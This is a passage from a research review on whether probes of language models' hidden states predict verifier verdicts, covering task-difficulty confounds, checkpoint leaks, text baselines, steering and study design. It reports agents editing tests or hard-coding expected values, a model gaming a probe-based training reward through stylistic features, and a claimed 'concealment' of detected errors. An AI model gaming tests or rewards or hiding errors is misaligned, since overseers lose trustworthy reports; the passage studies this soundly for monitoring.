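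A probe trained on many tasks together gets most of its score from detecting difficulty, so it may miss a weaker signal about the individual attempt. Bulut checked for this after finishing the planned analysis. He subtracted each problem's average hidden state, which removes what all its solutions share, and trained a new probe on the remainder. The new probe detected a small signal that the original had missed. It was still at chance after four tokens (0.490), but scored 0.556 after 32 tokens (interval 0.522 to 0.588) and between 0.52 and 0.54 later on.

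An average can also obscure strong signals on individual problems. Bulut trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems, and the probes for three of them had an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.92 after only four tokens. On two of these three problems, failed solutions were four to six times shorter than successful ones, because the model sometimes answered with hardly any reasoning. The three problems contained only 84 of the 2,178 failures, so they had little effect on an average that weights problems by their number of failures. They might be the most useful cases in the dataset for a user who cares about rare failures on easy problems.

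All these probes are also linear and read one point in the run or a few tokens, so a method that combined many tokens might find more. Still, the two studies show that the large pooled scores they examined came mostly from differences between tasks.

### Checkpoints that reveal the future

Some studies apply a probe at a fixed fraction of a run's final length, such as a quarter of the way through, but that point can't be identified until the run ends. A quarter of a 40-turn run is ten turns, and a quarter of a 12-turn run is three, so the amount of text at the checkpoint reveals how long the run will be. Since final length often differs between passing and failing runs, this leaks information about the outcome to the probe.

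Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured this leak with Automata, a published monitor that describes an agent's run as a sequence of states. Their rebuilt version had a pooled AUROC of 0.806 on complete runs, close to the 0.799 in the original paper. It scored 0.630 at the 25% mark of each run, but 0.566 at a fixed turn that gave it about the same amount of the run. Final length alone scored 0.614, which suggests that most of the difference between those two scores came from the leak.

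The same concern applies to hidden states, which encode position in the text almost perfectly. Afzal and colleagues, for example, applied their probes after each tenth of a solution, so the probes could have relied on the solution's final length. Applying probes after a fixed number of turns or tokens avoids this problem.

With fixed checkpoints, short runs end before the later ones, so a rising score may reflect a change in which runs remain. Researchers can check this by tracking only the runs that reach the last checkpoint.

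### Stronger signals later in the run and in weaker models

On the SWE-agent data, predictors that used the visible run did find a signal, and it grew:

| Turns observed | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 0.746 | 0.653 |

Among the 63,657 runs that lasted at least ten turns, within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so the rise is not just a result of short runs dropping out. On SWE-rebench, however, within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.51 from the second turn to the twentieth.

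Early signals may be weak partly because the run hasn't gone wrong yet. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents and located the decisive error in each. The median was at step 7, which the paper describes as early, but about half of the decisive errors came later. A probe after the first or third turn therefore often has to predict a mistake that the agent hasn't made yet.

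The difference between the SWE-agent and SWE-rebench results may come from the models, since the SWE-rebench data come from a much stronger one. Across the 17 models on LiveClawBench, within-task AUROC fell as capability rose, with a rank correlation of −0.66. It was 0.832 for the weakest model, and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. In the SWE-agent data, within-task AUROC after ten turns was also higher for the smallest Llama model (0.636) than for the largest (0.569).

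The scores for individual LiveClawBench models are imprecise. Each task had three runs, so a mixed task provides only two pairs, and a model had about 29 mixed tasks on average. A predictor with no information would typically score about 0.08 above or below 0.5. The 0.444 is therefore consistent with chance, while 0.832 is hard to explain by chance unless the weakest model had very few mixed tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues call the trend an association because the models differ in more than capability.

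Weak models may simply fail in more obvious ways, such as repeating the same search. Even these signs need to be compared across attempts at the same task. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) found that search loops were the clearest sign of failure among the behaviours it tested, but many of its warning signs also became more common as tasks got harder.

Probes applied to finished work do better than probes applied earlier. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tested six diffusion models for code, which write by repeatedly revising a partly masked program instead of adding one token at a time. They compared passing programs only with failing programs for the same problem, and probes on the best layers reached AUROCs of about 0.68 to 0.82.

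In a follow-up, a probe on one of these models scored 0.842, against 0.838 for a measure of the model's own confidence. On Qwen2.5-Coder, an ordinary language model, the probe scored 0.677 and the confidence measure 0.703. The first comparison used only 95 programs for 19 problems, and the researchers chose the best layer using the same data they used to report its score, so the probes' figures are somewhat inflated. The figures are still well above those of early probes on stronger agents. Kirin also found a positive result before the answer, with a within-question AUROC of 0.740, though on only 73 pairs.

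### Which signal suits which decision

Difficulty information helps someone decide where to use computation. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues simulated this by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token limit, aiming to solve as many different tasks as possible. With 2 million tokens, attempting Qwen's tasks in turn solved 53. A policy that favoured tasks with a high expected success rate relative to their token use solved 162, close to the 173 solved by a policy that used the true success rates.

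The expected success rates came partly from the other model's results, which works because the same tasks were hard for both models (their success rates had a correlation of 0.86). But part of the gain came from choosing cheap tasks, and the policy used each task's average cost from the complete record, which would not exist for a new task.

Choosing among several finished answers to the same question requires a score that differs between answers, which a difficulty score does not. *HSRM* (2026) proposes a scorer that reads hidden states at the end of each reasoning step, and selects the answer with the highest score. The natural way to test such a method is to compare answers within each task. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compares its selection methods only on mixed prompts, which have both correct and incorrect answers,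 because all methods do equally well on the rest.

Deciding whether to stop a run also requires information about that run, at least when the choice of task already accounts for difficulty. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues added a monitor to their allocation policy for Laguna that could stop a run after five turns. With the monitor, the policy solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks, depending on the budget, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Stopping runs without allocating by difficulty solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than allocation did.

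They then simulated monitors of different quality. Stopping runs began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million. The early monitors they had tested scored 0.50 to 0.55. The required AUROC is lower with the larger budget, presumably because the policy runs out of easy tasks and has to attempt more runs that will fail. If the monitor's mistakes were concentrated on hard tasks, the required AUROC rose to between 0.90 and 1.00. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor gave no benefit until the budget reached 25 million tokens.

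These thresholds apply when the measure is the number of tasks solved within a budget, as in the simulation. Ruan and colleagues instead measured tokens saved while keeping a chosen share of successes, so the savings they reported are compatible with the simulation's results. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also discuss FailFast–RestartSmart, a system with which Wang and colleagues (2026) reported savings of 15% to 20% from stopping and restarting coding agents. The system raises no alarms during an agent's first 20 steps, and its training data include pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task.

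## Controlled experiments: leaks, visible text and interventions

Comparing attempts at the same task rules out task difficulty as an explanation for a probe's score, but other explanations remain. The verdict may have leaked into the probe's input, or the probe may pick up something equally visible in the model's text. Even if hidden states contain more information about success than the text does, the model may not use it.

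Three claims are easy to confuse: that the hidden state predicts the verdict, that it adds information to the visible text, and that the model uses the information the probe detects. A high AUROC supports only the first, and only if nothing has leaked. To support the second, researchers have to beat a good predictor based on the same text. To support the third, they have to intervene by changing the model's internal computation and observing how its behavior changes.

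### Three leaks in one study

Kirin's study is a good case because the fourth version of this single-author preprint (November 2026) narrows several claims from earlier versions. The model, Ouro-RLTT, is a 2.6-billion-parameter looped model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. The probe used activations from three layers on each loop, averaged over the tokens, giving 24,576 numbers per answer. The tasks were GSM8K and synthetic logic questions that list facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown.

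In the earlier versions, the probe read everything above the final-answer line. Adding the hidden states to surface features raised the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.80 on GSM8K and from 0.65 to 0.76 on the logic questions. Kirin described this result as "strictly pre-answer" but has since withdrawn the description because of three faults.

On GSM8K, the text also ended early if the reference answer appeared before the final line, so that the probe couldn't read it. But the verifier used the same reference answer to label solutions, so the place where the text stopped leaked part of the verdict. If the reference answer is 18, for example, the text of a correct solution stops just before the first 18, perhaps in the middle of a calculation, while a wrong solution that never mentions 18 continues to the final line.

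The limit on output length, a problem described in the theory section, distorted the labels even more. In a rerun on 600 other GSM8K problems, 60.6% of the answers counted as correct under the original limit of 224 tokens. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the parser could read were correct. The original procedure had wrongly failed 747 of the 2,400 answers, about four fifths of all the answers it failed.

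On the logic questions, many cuts came too late, since 56% of the parseable answers had already stated the correct conclusion. Other cuts came too early, because the model often wrote an empty "FINAL ANSWER" line before it began to reason, so the cut removed the reasoning. The resulting AUROC mixed checks of stated answers with forecasts made from little more than the question.

### The repaired test

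For the new test, Kirin generated answers to 599 fresh logic questions and kept only the first 48 tokens of each. This was the longest cutoff at which a program found no stated conclusion in at least 75% of the training answers. Kirin fixed the rule for choosing the cutoff before generating the data, and the rule used no verdicts. Cutting every answer at the same length also prevents the leak through final length described earlier.

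Among the 412 held-out answers that stated no conclusion within 48 tokens, the probe predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.758. Token confidence, based on the probabilities of those same tokens, reached 0.515. The difference was 0.243, with a 95% interval from 0.129 to 0.365. The interval is wide because only 45 of the answers were wrong.

Question difficulty explained much of this. A second test used 1,164 harder questions and a stronger baseline, which combined token confidence with six facts about the question, such as its length and the number of steps in the proof. The baseline scored 0.681, the hidden states 0.683, and the two together 0.734. The gain of 0.053 over the baseline had an interval from −0.006 to 0.109, so the test did not settle whether the hidden states add anything across questions.

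The result also depended on how the analysis code broke ties when it divided the questions into groups for cross-validation. The code didn't specify a rule, and across 31 random ways of breaking ties, the interval excluded zero 16 times. The baseline was also unusually demanding because one of its six facts was the correct option, which nobody would know for a new question. Kirin included it because the hidden states contained information about the correct option.

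A mistake in the earlier versions made such comparisons less informative. They compressed the hidden states and surface features together. Because the hidden states had thousands of values and there were only a handful of surface features, the surface features kept almost no weight (0.011% in one dataset), and the "combined" probe was in effect the hidden-state probe alone. In the new version, Kirin compressed only the hidden states and added the other features afterwards.

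The result was clearer in the within-question comparison, where the probe scored the correct answer above the incorrect one in 74% of the 73 held-out pairs (interval 64% to 83%) and the baseline did so in 52%.

The probe may mostly be detecting how early an answer reaches its conclusion. Scoring every answer with a probe that had not been trained on its question gave 237 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The incorrect answer reached its conclusion first in 185 of them. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the others. Kirin made this check after seeing the main result, so this explanation needs a new test.

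The same-question result has not been replicated elsewhere. On GSM8K the probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly, and on a sister model it ranked 57% of 102 logic pairs correctly. Both intervals include 50%, but they are also consistent with a modest effect. These results are closer to the within-task null results for early probes on other models than to the 74%.

### What a reader of the text can predict

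Kirin also trained three classifiers on the visible text, giving each the question and the same 48 tokens of the answer. One used counts of words and character sequences. The other two were fine-tuned language models, DeBERTa-v3-large and Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Predictor | First set, AUROC across questions | Second set, AUROC within questions (73 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 0.758 | 0.74 |
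| Word and character counts | 0.641 | 0.75 |
| DeBERTa | 0.770 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.552 | 0.62 |

The best text reader did about as well as the probe in each column. Anyone who tested only the word counts and Qwen on the first set would have concluded that the hidden states held information missing from the text.

A text reader's failure is weak evidence that the information isn't in the text, because a better reader might find it. In principle one always could, since the model computes its hidden states from the text by a fixed procedure that a reader could repeat. A probe that beats a text reader therefore shows only that the information is easier to extract from the hidden states than from the text, for readers of that kind trained on that many examples. This can still be useful, since running a linear probe takes much less compute than running a second language model.

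The tie shows that internal access wasn't necessary to reach that score, but the two predictors may rely on different cues. The tie is also not entirely secure, because when Kirin relabelled the first set using each answer's first stated conclusion instead of its last, DeBERTa fell to 0.523 while the probe scored 0.777. Only 29 held-out answers were wrong under the new labels, so either score could be off by a lot.

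Simple surface features were enough for choosing among finished answers. On 39 logic questions where the four attempts included both correct and incorrect answers, the probe picked a correct one 34 times, compared with about 23 expected from random choice. A selector that used only features such as length and whether the answer had a final line picked a correct one 35 times, largely by avoiding answers that the parser couldn't read. The probe was more useful for deciding which answers to withhold. When 30% were withheld, 92.6% of the rest were correct using the probe, compared with 88.4% using surface features. But once several attempts at a question are complete, their agreement is itself a strong signal, and the early probe added nothing measurable to a baseline that included it.

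Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) go further in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, concluding that the model hides errors it has detected. They trained probes on Qwen2.5-3B's solutions to MATH problems. After the first step of reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.787, compared with 0.590 for a word-based classifier of that step. They call this difference a "concealment gap".

The comparison doesn't support that conclusion. As with Ruan and colleagues' first-round probes, the baseline had no access to the problem, so the probe's advantage could come from recognising hard problems. A word-based classifier also extracts limited information from text, as Kirin's results show. The probe's figure comes from only 89 solutions, with an interval from 0.634 to 0.840, so the real gap could be small. Yuan and colleagues did compare solutions to the same problem, and for this model the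 wrong ones had higher average error scores (0.48 against 0.28). But those scores came from complete solutions on 18 mixed problems, so they don't show what the model had detected after one step.

Visible text sometimes predicts correctness better than hidden states do. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, had small models write the conclusions of logical arguments. When correctness meant matching keywords, ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and format, predicted it about as well as the hidden states did (0.870 against 0.856). After two language-model judges relabelled the answers, the share marked correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. With these stricter labels, the text features scored 0.947 for a 4-billion-parameter model, while the hidden-state probe scored 0.818. These models often failed by writing fragments, which are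 easy to spot in the text.

### A verdict on the input is not a verdict on the run

The best-known result of the same paper seems to be a clear case of hidden knowledge. Villuri and colleagues showed Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 arguments and asked whether each one's proposed conclusion followed. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the rest had been made invalid by a single change. The model answered YES every time, but a linear probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, on arguments whose logical structure was absent from the probe's training data.

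The label here was whether the displayed conclusion follows from the premises, which is a property of the input. Because the model always answers YES, it is right exactly when the conclusion is valid, so the label matches the verdict on each of its runs. The label and the verdict would differ for a model whose answers vary. Suppose a better model judged every item correctly except five valid conclusions, which it rejected. A probe could still separate valid from invalid conclusions perfectly, but it would give the five failed runs the same high score as the successful runs on valid conclusions.

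Finding errors would require comparing the probe's judgement with the model's answer. On the 82 items that the larger Qwen3-4B got wrong, a probe judged correctly 63.4% of the time. This is better evidence of knowledge that a model fails to express, because the model actually got these items wrong.

For the small model, most of the information about validity was visible in its output scores. The difference between its scores for YES and NO separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. Valid conclusions tended to get a higher score for YES, but the model was so biased towards YES that it also gave that answer for every invalid one. Moving the threshold between the two answers, with no access to the hidden states, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Showing the model four worked examples had about the same effect.

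The probe also relied partly on plausibility. A probe still identified valid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.817 when the premises were removed, even though validity depends on the premises. This is probably because some of the altered sentences sounded odd. The premises mattered most when the alteration swapped two roles but kept the same words. In those cases, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

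Villuri and colleagues removed plausibility as a cue altogether in a second task. The model read a series of moves on a grid and judged whether a proposed final position was correct. Every false position was the true endpoint of another series. A probe given only the position scored 0.500. With the moves available, the probe scored 0.704 on short paths, compared with 0.587 for the model's own YES and NO scores. The probe's score fell to 0.581 on longer paths, so the method doesn't find knowledge in every case.

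### What random labels rule out

A probe can score well because of something it has learned itself, rather than something the hidden states contain. Villuri and colleagues credit this concern to Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In a control task, each item gets a random label, which stays the same wherever the item appears. In a verifier study, a researcher could toss a coin for each maths problem and use the result as the label for every run of that problem.

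The hidden states can't contain information about the coin tosses, but a probe can still predict them by identifying each problem and memorising its label. If the probe does nearly as well on coin tosses as on real verdicts, its good score on the verdicts may come from memorisation. When the test problems are new, memorisation doesn't help, and the control should score about 0.5. A much higher score suggests that runs of the same problem ended up in both training and test data.

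A simpler version of the check is to shuffle the verdicts at random, and probes trained on the shuffled verdicts usually score about 0.5. A separate experiment by Kirin, which ranked finished candidate answers from several fields, was an exception. The probe at layer 8 picked a best candidate in 40% of cases on the first loop, 56% on the second and 63% on the third, where chance was 28%. Kirin concludes that most of the information becomes readable with the second loop. But probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 33% and 42%, well above chance, and Kirin couldn't find out why. The first-loop probe beat its own shuffled control by only about 6 points, which is weak evidence that the first loop contains any readable signal.

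A shuffled control at chance leaves other explanations open, as with Silva and colleagues' coding probes. It would not have exposed the cut-point leak on GSM8K, because shuffling the verdicts also breaks their link to where the text stops. The control would fall to chance while the leak remained in the real result.

In a Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a few numbers to reach a target. Their probes on shuffled labels scored 0.48 to 0.51, near chance, as expected. But scoring runs along randomly chosen directions in the hidden states sometimes gave an AUROC as high as 0.74. Right and wrong solutions evidently differed in many ways, so a probe that picks up one of these differences may not have found the model's own assessment of its answer.

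### Steering towards success

The usual intervention is steering. The researcher adds the probe's direction *w* to the hidden state while the model writes,

$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

where α sets the strength of the push, and checks whether the model succeeds more often.

Kirin chose the direction in seven ways, including the probe's own weights, the difference between the average states of successful and failed answers, and small networks trained to produce the push. Steering changed the outputs but didn't consistently raise success. One of the networks had raised its reward in training, but on 12 held-out tasks with four runs each, steering with it produced 23 successes out of 48 (47.9%), compared with 22 (45.8%) for a random direction and 21 (43.8%) without steering.

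Such tests could miss a considerable effect because some used only six tasks, the pushes were small, and the directions came from older probes rather than the repaired 48-token test. Kirin accepts that other methods might work.

Yeung and Ramaswamy also found no clear effect when they pushed the hidden state at the end of the reasoning on 97 attempts. Accuracy was 57.7% without a push, between 51.5% and 59.8% with pushes along the probe's direction, and between 54.6% and 63.9% with pushes along random directions. By that point the model only had to write its answer, so even a direction that influences reasoning would have had little left to change.

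Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using their probe and concluded that its signal is "diagnostic, not causal". Two of the four did not alter the model's hidden states. One used the probe to pick the best of several finished solutions, and the other used it to decide when to prompt the model for a revision. These two tests measure how useful the probe is, but they don't show whether the model relies on the same information. With 12 solutions per problem, the probe's pick was right 62% of the time for the 3-billion-parameter model, close to the 56% for a random choice and well below the 75% for a majority vote. This is poor for a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 across problems, and suggests that much of that AUROC came from differences in difficulty between problems.

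In steering experiments, Yuan and colleagues subtracted the "error direction" from the hidden state, which raised accuracy by at most 3 points for the smaller model and 4 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. They also copied hidden states from correct solutions into new attempts. Mixing the two states in equal parts reduced the smaller model's accuracy from 65% to zero. They consider this their strongest evidence that the signal isn't causal, but a change that stops a model from writing coherent text can't show which parts of its hidden state it normally uses.

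On problems with mixed outcomes, subtracting the error direction raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 33% to 47% at both strengths tested. Those percentages would match a test with 15 attempts, and if so, successes rose from five to seven. That is far too small a change to show that steering works, but it doesn't fit the claim that every intervention failed.

Measuring only accuracy could also miss a signal that the model uses. A model could use an internal sign of failure to decide whether to recheck its work, and steering that signal might change how often it rechecks without making it any better at mathematics. Kirin compares the signal to a fuel gauge, since pushing the needle doesn't fill the tank, but a driver would still stop for petrol if someone moved the needle to empty. To find out whether a model uses such a signal, researchers should measure the behaviour that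 the signal would control.

### Components the model does use

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown until it wrote in a fixed format. The model tries one arithmetic combination after another and marks each as "this works" or as "not" followed by the target. Given the numbers 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, for example, it eventually finds 40 × 14 / 20.

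Linear probes on the hidden state just before the mark predicted which mark the model would write, usually with over 90% accuracy. The label was the model's own judgement rather than an external verdict, although the two agree whenever the model marks an attempt correctly. A probe trained on this label could predict every mark without detecting any of the model's marking errors.

Lee and colleagues then looked for attention heads, the components that copy information from earlier tokens, that focused on the target number in the prompt. Switching off 33 of the model's 576 heads stopped it from accepting correct solutions in nearly all of 300 test cases, and switching off just three was enough. The model marked the right combination as wrong and kept searching. As a control, they switched off the same number of randomly chosen heads. Adding the probe's direction to the hidden state could also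 reverse the model's judgement, but they give only individual examples of this.

This is good evidence that a model can act on an internal check of its work when the check is simple. The target is in the prompt, so the model only has to compare two numbers after finishing a calculation, rather than predict whether an unfinished attempt will succeed. The effect was also less clean in a larger model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. With hundreds of its heads switched off, it often rejected the right solution at first and then corrected itself, so it probably has other ways of checking.

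Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, first identified hidden-state information that the model uses to solve a task, then used it to predict whether the model's answers would be right, reversing the usual order. In one task, Llama-3-8B-Instruct has to say whether an item's price lies between two bounds. A simple algorithm for this compares the price with each bound and answers yes if it passes both comparisons.

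To find where the model stores the result of a comparison, they copied part of the hidden state from one prompt into another. Suppose the price in the first prompt is below its lower bound and the price in the second is within its bounds. If the copied part contains the result of the comparison with the lower bound, the model's answer to the second prompt should change from yes to no. A search procedure finds the part of the hidden state for which copying most often has the effect the algorithm predicts.

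For a new prompt, the main method copies the same part of its hidden state into several prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. The score is the share of these swaps that give the expected answer. A low score suggests that the model hasn't computed the comparison properly, so its answer to the new prompt is less likely to be right. The method needs no examples of failure.

The swapping method's advantage appeared when the prompts changed. On the original price prompts, an ordinary probe on the last token had an AUROC of 0.955 and the swapping method 0.907. After the researchers changed the currency format, the probe fell to 0.627 and the swapping method only to 0.856. Across five tasks with two such changes each, swapping was the best method in eight of the ten cases. It did less well on MMLU, whose multiple-choice questions cover many subjects and share little beyond their format.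 On the original MMLU questions, the model's confidence was a better predictor than the swapping method (0.810 against 0.785).

The method requires a known algorithm for the task, which rules it out for most mathematics and programming problems. The price task doesn't need the method, because anyone who knows the algorithm can compute the answer. Huang, Tao and colleagues show that information the model uses can predict success more reliably than information that merely correlates with success. But the information in this case is the result of a comparison that the model uses to answer the question, and the experiment doesn't show that the model also represents whether its answer is right.

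### A probe as a training reward

If a probe predicts the verifier's verdict well, developers might want to train the model on the probe's score, especially for tasks without a verifier. Yeung and Ramaswamy tried this on Countdown, where a verifier could measure the result. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.98 at the end of the reasoning. When they used it to choose the best of 16 solutions, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 67.0%. When they used its score as the reward in reinforcement learning, accuracy fell by 25 points in a model that had already been trained on the verifier's verdicts, and by 22 points in a model that had not.

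They attribute the fall to stylistic features that correlated with correct answers in the probe's training data. During reinforcement learning, the model could get a high score by producing more of these features without solving the puzzle. The probe's AUROC did not reveal this problem because it was measured on solutions written before the model was trained to raise the probe's score.

After this training, pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction appeared to raise accuracy by 8 points more than pushing it in a random direction. Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that the training had partly turned a direction that only predicted success into one that influences it. The evidence is weak, because their original steering test found no effect despite differences of up to 7 points.

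When the verifier's reward was multiplied by the probe's score, a wrong answer received very little reward even if the probe scored it highly, and the model did not collapse. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but the increase was not statistically significant.

This is a single student project, and it ran its training experiments only on a very small model, not on the larger one it also used. Its results also differ from those of Jiang and colleagues, whose hidden-state probe for shortcuts stayed accurate while they trained a model against it. They used their probe to penalise certain runs, whereas the student project used its probe in place of the verifier, as the model's only measure of success.

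## Requirements for using verifier outcomes as targets

Suppose a team wants to test whether a coding agent's hidden states partway through a run predict whether the run will fix the bug. The team has an open model, the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and enough compute for 5,000 runs. It has to make most of the important decisions before the first run.

### The criterion and the claim

A team using verifier outcomes as targets first defines success. When the task is to fix a reported issue in code, success means that the patch resolves the issue, leaves other behaviour intact and doesn't tamper with the tests. If the team defined success as passing the tests, the verifier's verdict could never be wrong, because the definition would only describe the verifier.

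Next, the team chooses to monitor the run rather than forecast success from the prompt or check the finished patch. It claims that after ten turns, hidden states distinguish attempts that will succeed from attempts at the same task that will fail. This claim determines much of the design, because testing it requires repeated attempts at each task, hidden states read at a fixed turn and an AUROC computed within each task.

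NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends defining precisely and in advance what will be measured, and describes preregistration as best practice. The guide covers tests without agents but says its advice also applies to many agent evaluations.

Using verifier outcomes as targets requires discipline in applying decision rules. Bulut put each rule in a dated document before seeing the outcomes it governed. When one pilot check required agreement on all eight cases and only seven agreed, he recorded a failure instead of loosening the rule.

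### The verifier and its version

The team uses the benchmark's own tests because their results depend on what the code does, not on how convincing it looks. Before any agent run, the team runs the tests several times on the developers' fix, which should pass, and on the unrepaired code, which should fail. The repetition helps catch tests that pass only sometimes. The team excludes tasks that fail these checks at this stage, when nobody can know which runs the exclusion would favour.

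Then the team freezes the verifier, because changing it later could change how runs are labeled. NAAIMES recommends logging the exact version of the evaluation code, the model version and all settings for prompts and scoring. The test environment also matters. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation didn't state a clear preference, so CAISI learned of the difference from transcripts the other evaluators had posted.

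### Runs that don't fit

The team also decides in advance how to label the awkward cases, because otherwise it could choose the rule that flatters the probe.

| Run | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the turn or token limit | Fail, flagged as cut off | The user has no fix by then |
| Leaves no patch, or one that won't apply | Fail, flagged as invalid | The issue remains |
| Edits the tests or hard-codes their expected values | Fail, flagged as an exploit, whatever the verdict | The criterion excludes it |
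| Crashes the test harness | Rerun the tests; fail if the patch crashes them again and the developers' fix doesn't | The patch may be the cause |
| Ends before turn ten | Keep the verdict, but leave the run out of the probe's test and report how many there were | It has no state at turn ten |

CAISI suggests discarding rule-breaking runs when they are rare and automatically marking them as failures when they are common. For a probe study, it seems better to mark them as failures and flag them in both cases, because discarded runs can't be used to test the probe. The flags also let the team recompute its results under other rules.

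The task prompt should also state the rules clearly. If they are ambiguous, the results partly measure how the model interprets them. To find violations, CAISI first used reviewer models that flagged too much, then had people remove the false alarms. The reviewer models became more reliable once they were given the intended solution.

### Saving the states

Before running the tests, the team saves the internal states that the probe will read, so that the test results can't influence where the reading stops. Storage limits how many states the team can keep. For a model with 40 layers and 2,048 numbers per state, at two bytes each, saving every state from a 36,000-token run takes about 6 gigabytes, and 5,000 such runs take about 30 terabytes. Silva and colleagues saved space by recording states at every fifth token. Saving four layers at one token takes only 16 kilobytes per run.

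A less resource-intensive option is to save the exact tokens and feed them back through the model later. Mammen and colleagues did this because fast serving software discards hidden states during generation. The replay should use the same weights and numerical precision, and it needs the original tokens because retokenizing saved text can give a different sequence. Mammen and colleagues removed runs that they couldn't replay faithfully before fitting any method.

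Teams usually replay runs after the verdict is known. This is harmless if they fixed the reading point beforehand, with a rule that uses neither the verdict nor the run's final length. When memory ran short, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues excluded long runs entirely. Truncating them would have made the probe's input text depend on the run's final length.

### How many attempts

Only mixed tasks, those with both successes and failures, count. The team therefore starts from the probability that a task will be mixed, which is $1-q^r-(1-q)^r$ for *r* attempts with success probability *q*. At *q* = 0.9, this is about 0.34 for four attempts and 0.65 for ten, so four attempts would miss about two thirds of tasks with this success rate.

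More attempts per task mean fewer tasks for the same money, so the team needs a way to compare plans. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give the standard deviation that within-task AUROC would have if the probe knew nothing. When every task has *r* attempts, their formula reduces to

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{r+1}{12\,W}}$$

where *W* is the total number of pairs of a pass and a fail from the same task. The smallest detectable AUROC is again 0.5 + 2.80σ, where 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for significance at the 5% level, and 0.84, for 80% power.

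Suppose the model always solves a fifth of the tasks, never solves two fifths, and solves each of the rest 90% of the time. These are the expected results of spending 5,000 runs in different ways:

| Attempts per task | Tasks | Mixed tasks | Same-task pairs | Smallest detectable AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 180 | 180 | 0.604 |
| 4 | 1,250 | 172 | 540 | 0.578 |
| 10 | 500 | 130 | 1,620 | 0.567 |
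| 20 | 250 | 88 | 3,420 | 0.563 |

Increasing the number of attempts per task helps a lot between two and four but hardly at all between ten and twenty. The formula also doesn't account for the possibility that a probe may work on only some tasks, which is a reason to prefer more tasks. Ten attempts at each of the 500 tasks is a sensible plan.

The published limit for Laguna-XS.2 is close to this, at about 0.554, based on 142 mixed tasks and a standard error of 0.0193. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of mixed tasks, if those tasks stay similar, so detecting a true value of 0.53 would take about 460 of them. With ten attempts per task, 40.6% of that model's tasks were mixed, so finding 460 would take more than 11,000 runs on more than 1,100 tasks, which is more tasks than SWE-bench Verified contains.

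Screening for tasks of middling difficulty can raise the number of mixed tasks, but the screen has to match the study's conditions. One of Bulut's screens selected problems that a model could solve within about 16,000 tokens, although his experiment gave it only about 1,000 tokens to continue from a partial solution. He recorded another failed check because too few problems were informative, then repaired the screen. Screening also limits the claim to the kinds of tasks that pass the screen. Three trial attempts would discard 73% of the tasks that the model solves nine times in ten, and a warning may be most useful on those tasks.

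### The audit

A random sample of passes gives the wrong-pass share, and a separate sample of fails gives the wrong-fail share. The 95% margin of error for a share *p* from *n* audited runs is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If about 5% of passes are wrong, auditing 200 passes gives an estimate of that share to within 3 percentage points, and auditing 50 gives one to within 6. If 20% of fails are wrong, a 3-point margin requires auditing nearly 700 fails, and a 5-point margin requires about 250. If reviewers find no errors in 200 passes, the true share of wrong passes could still be as high as 1.5%.

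However, a random sample of all passes isn't enough for a within-task study. If the tests in the planned study wrongly passed 2% of unsuccessful runs and made no other mistakes, only about 1.5% of all passes would be wrong. But most of the wrong passes would come from the 200 tasks that the model never solves, and about 37 of those tasks would wrongly look mixed. These 37 would supply about 18% of the same-task pairs.

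An audit that finds 1.5% would therefore look reassuring even though nearly a fifth of the pairs contained no real success. Correcting for this takes little work here. The team reads every pass on tasks with only one or two passes (about 40 patches) and a random sample of the rest, then weights the results to account for each run's chance of selection.

The team also checks whether errors vary with run length, the form of the patch or the probe's score, because errors related to the score can inflate AUROC. An audit of this size can find only large differences. With 100 passes each from long and short runs, and error rates around 5%, the team has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 9 percentage points. If the team suspects a particular variable, it can sample more heavily from that variable's two extremes.

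### The comparisons

| Comparison | Reason |
|---|---|
| Training and test data split by task | Attempts at the same task resemble each other |
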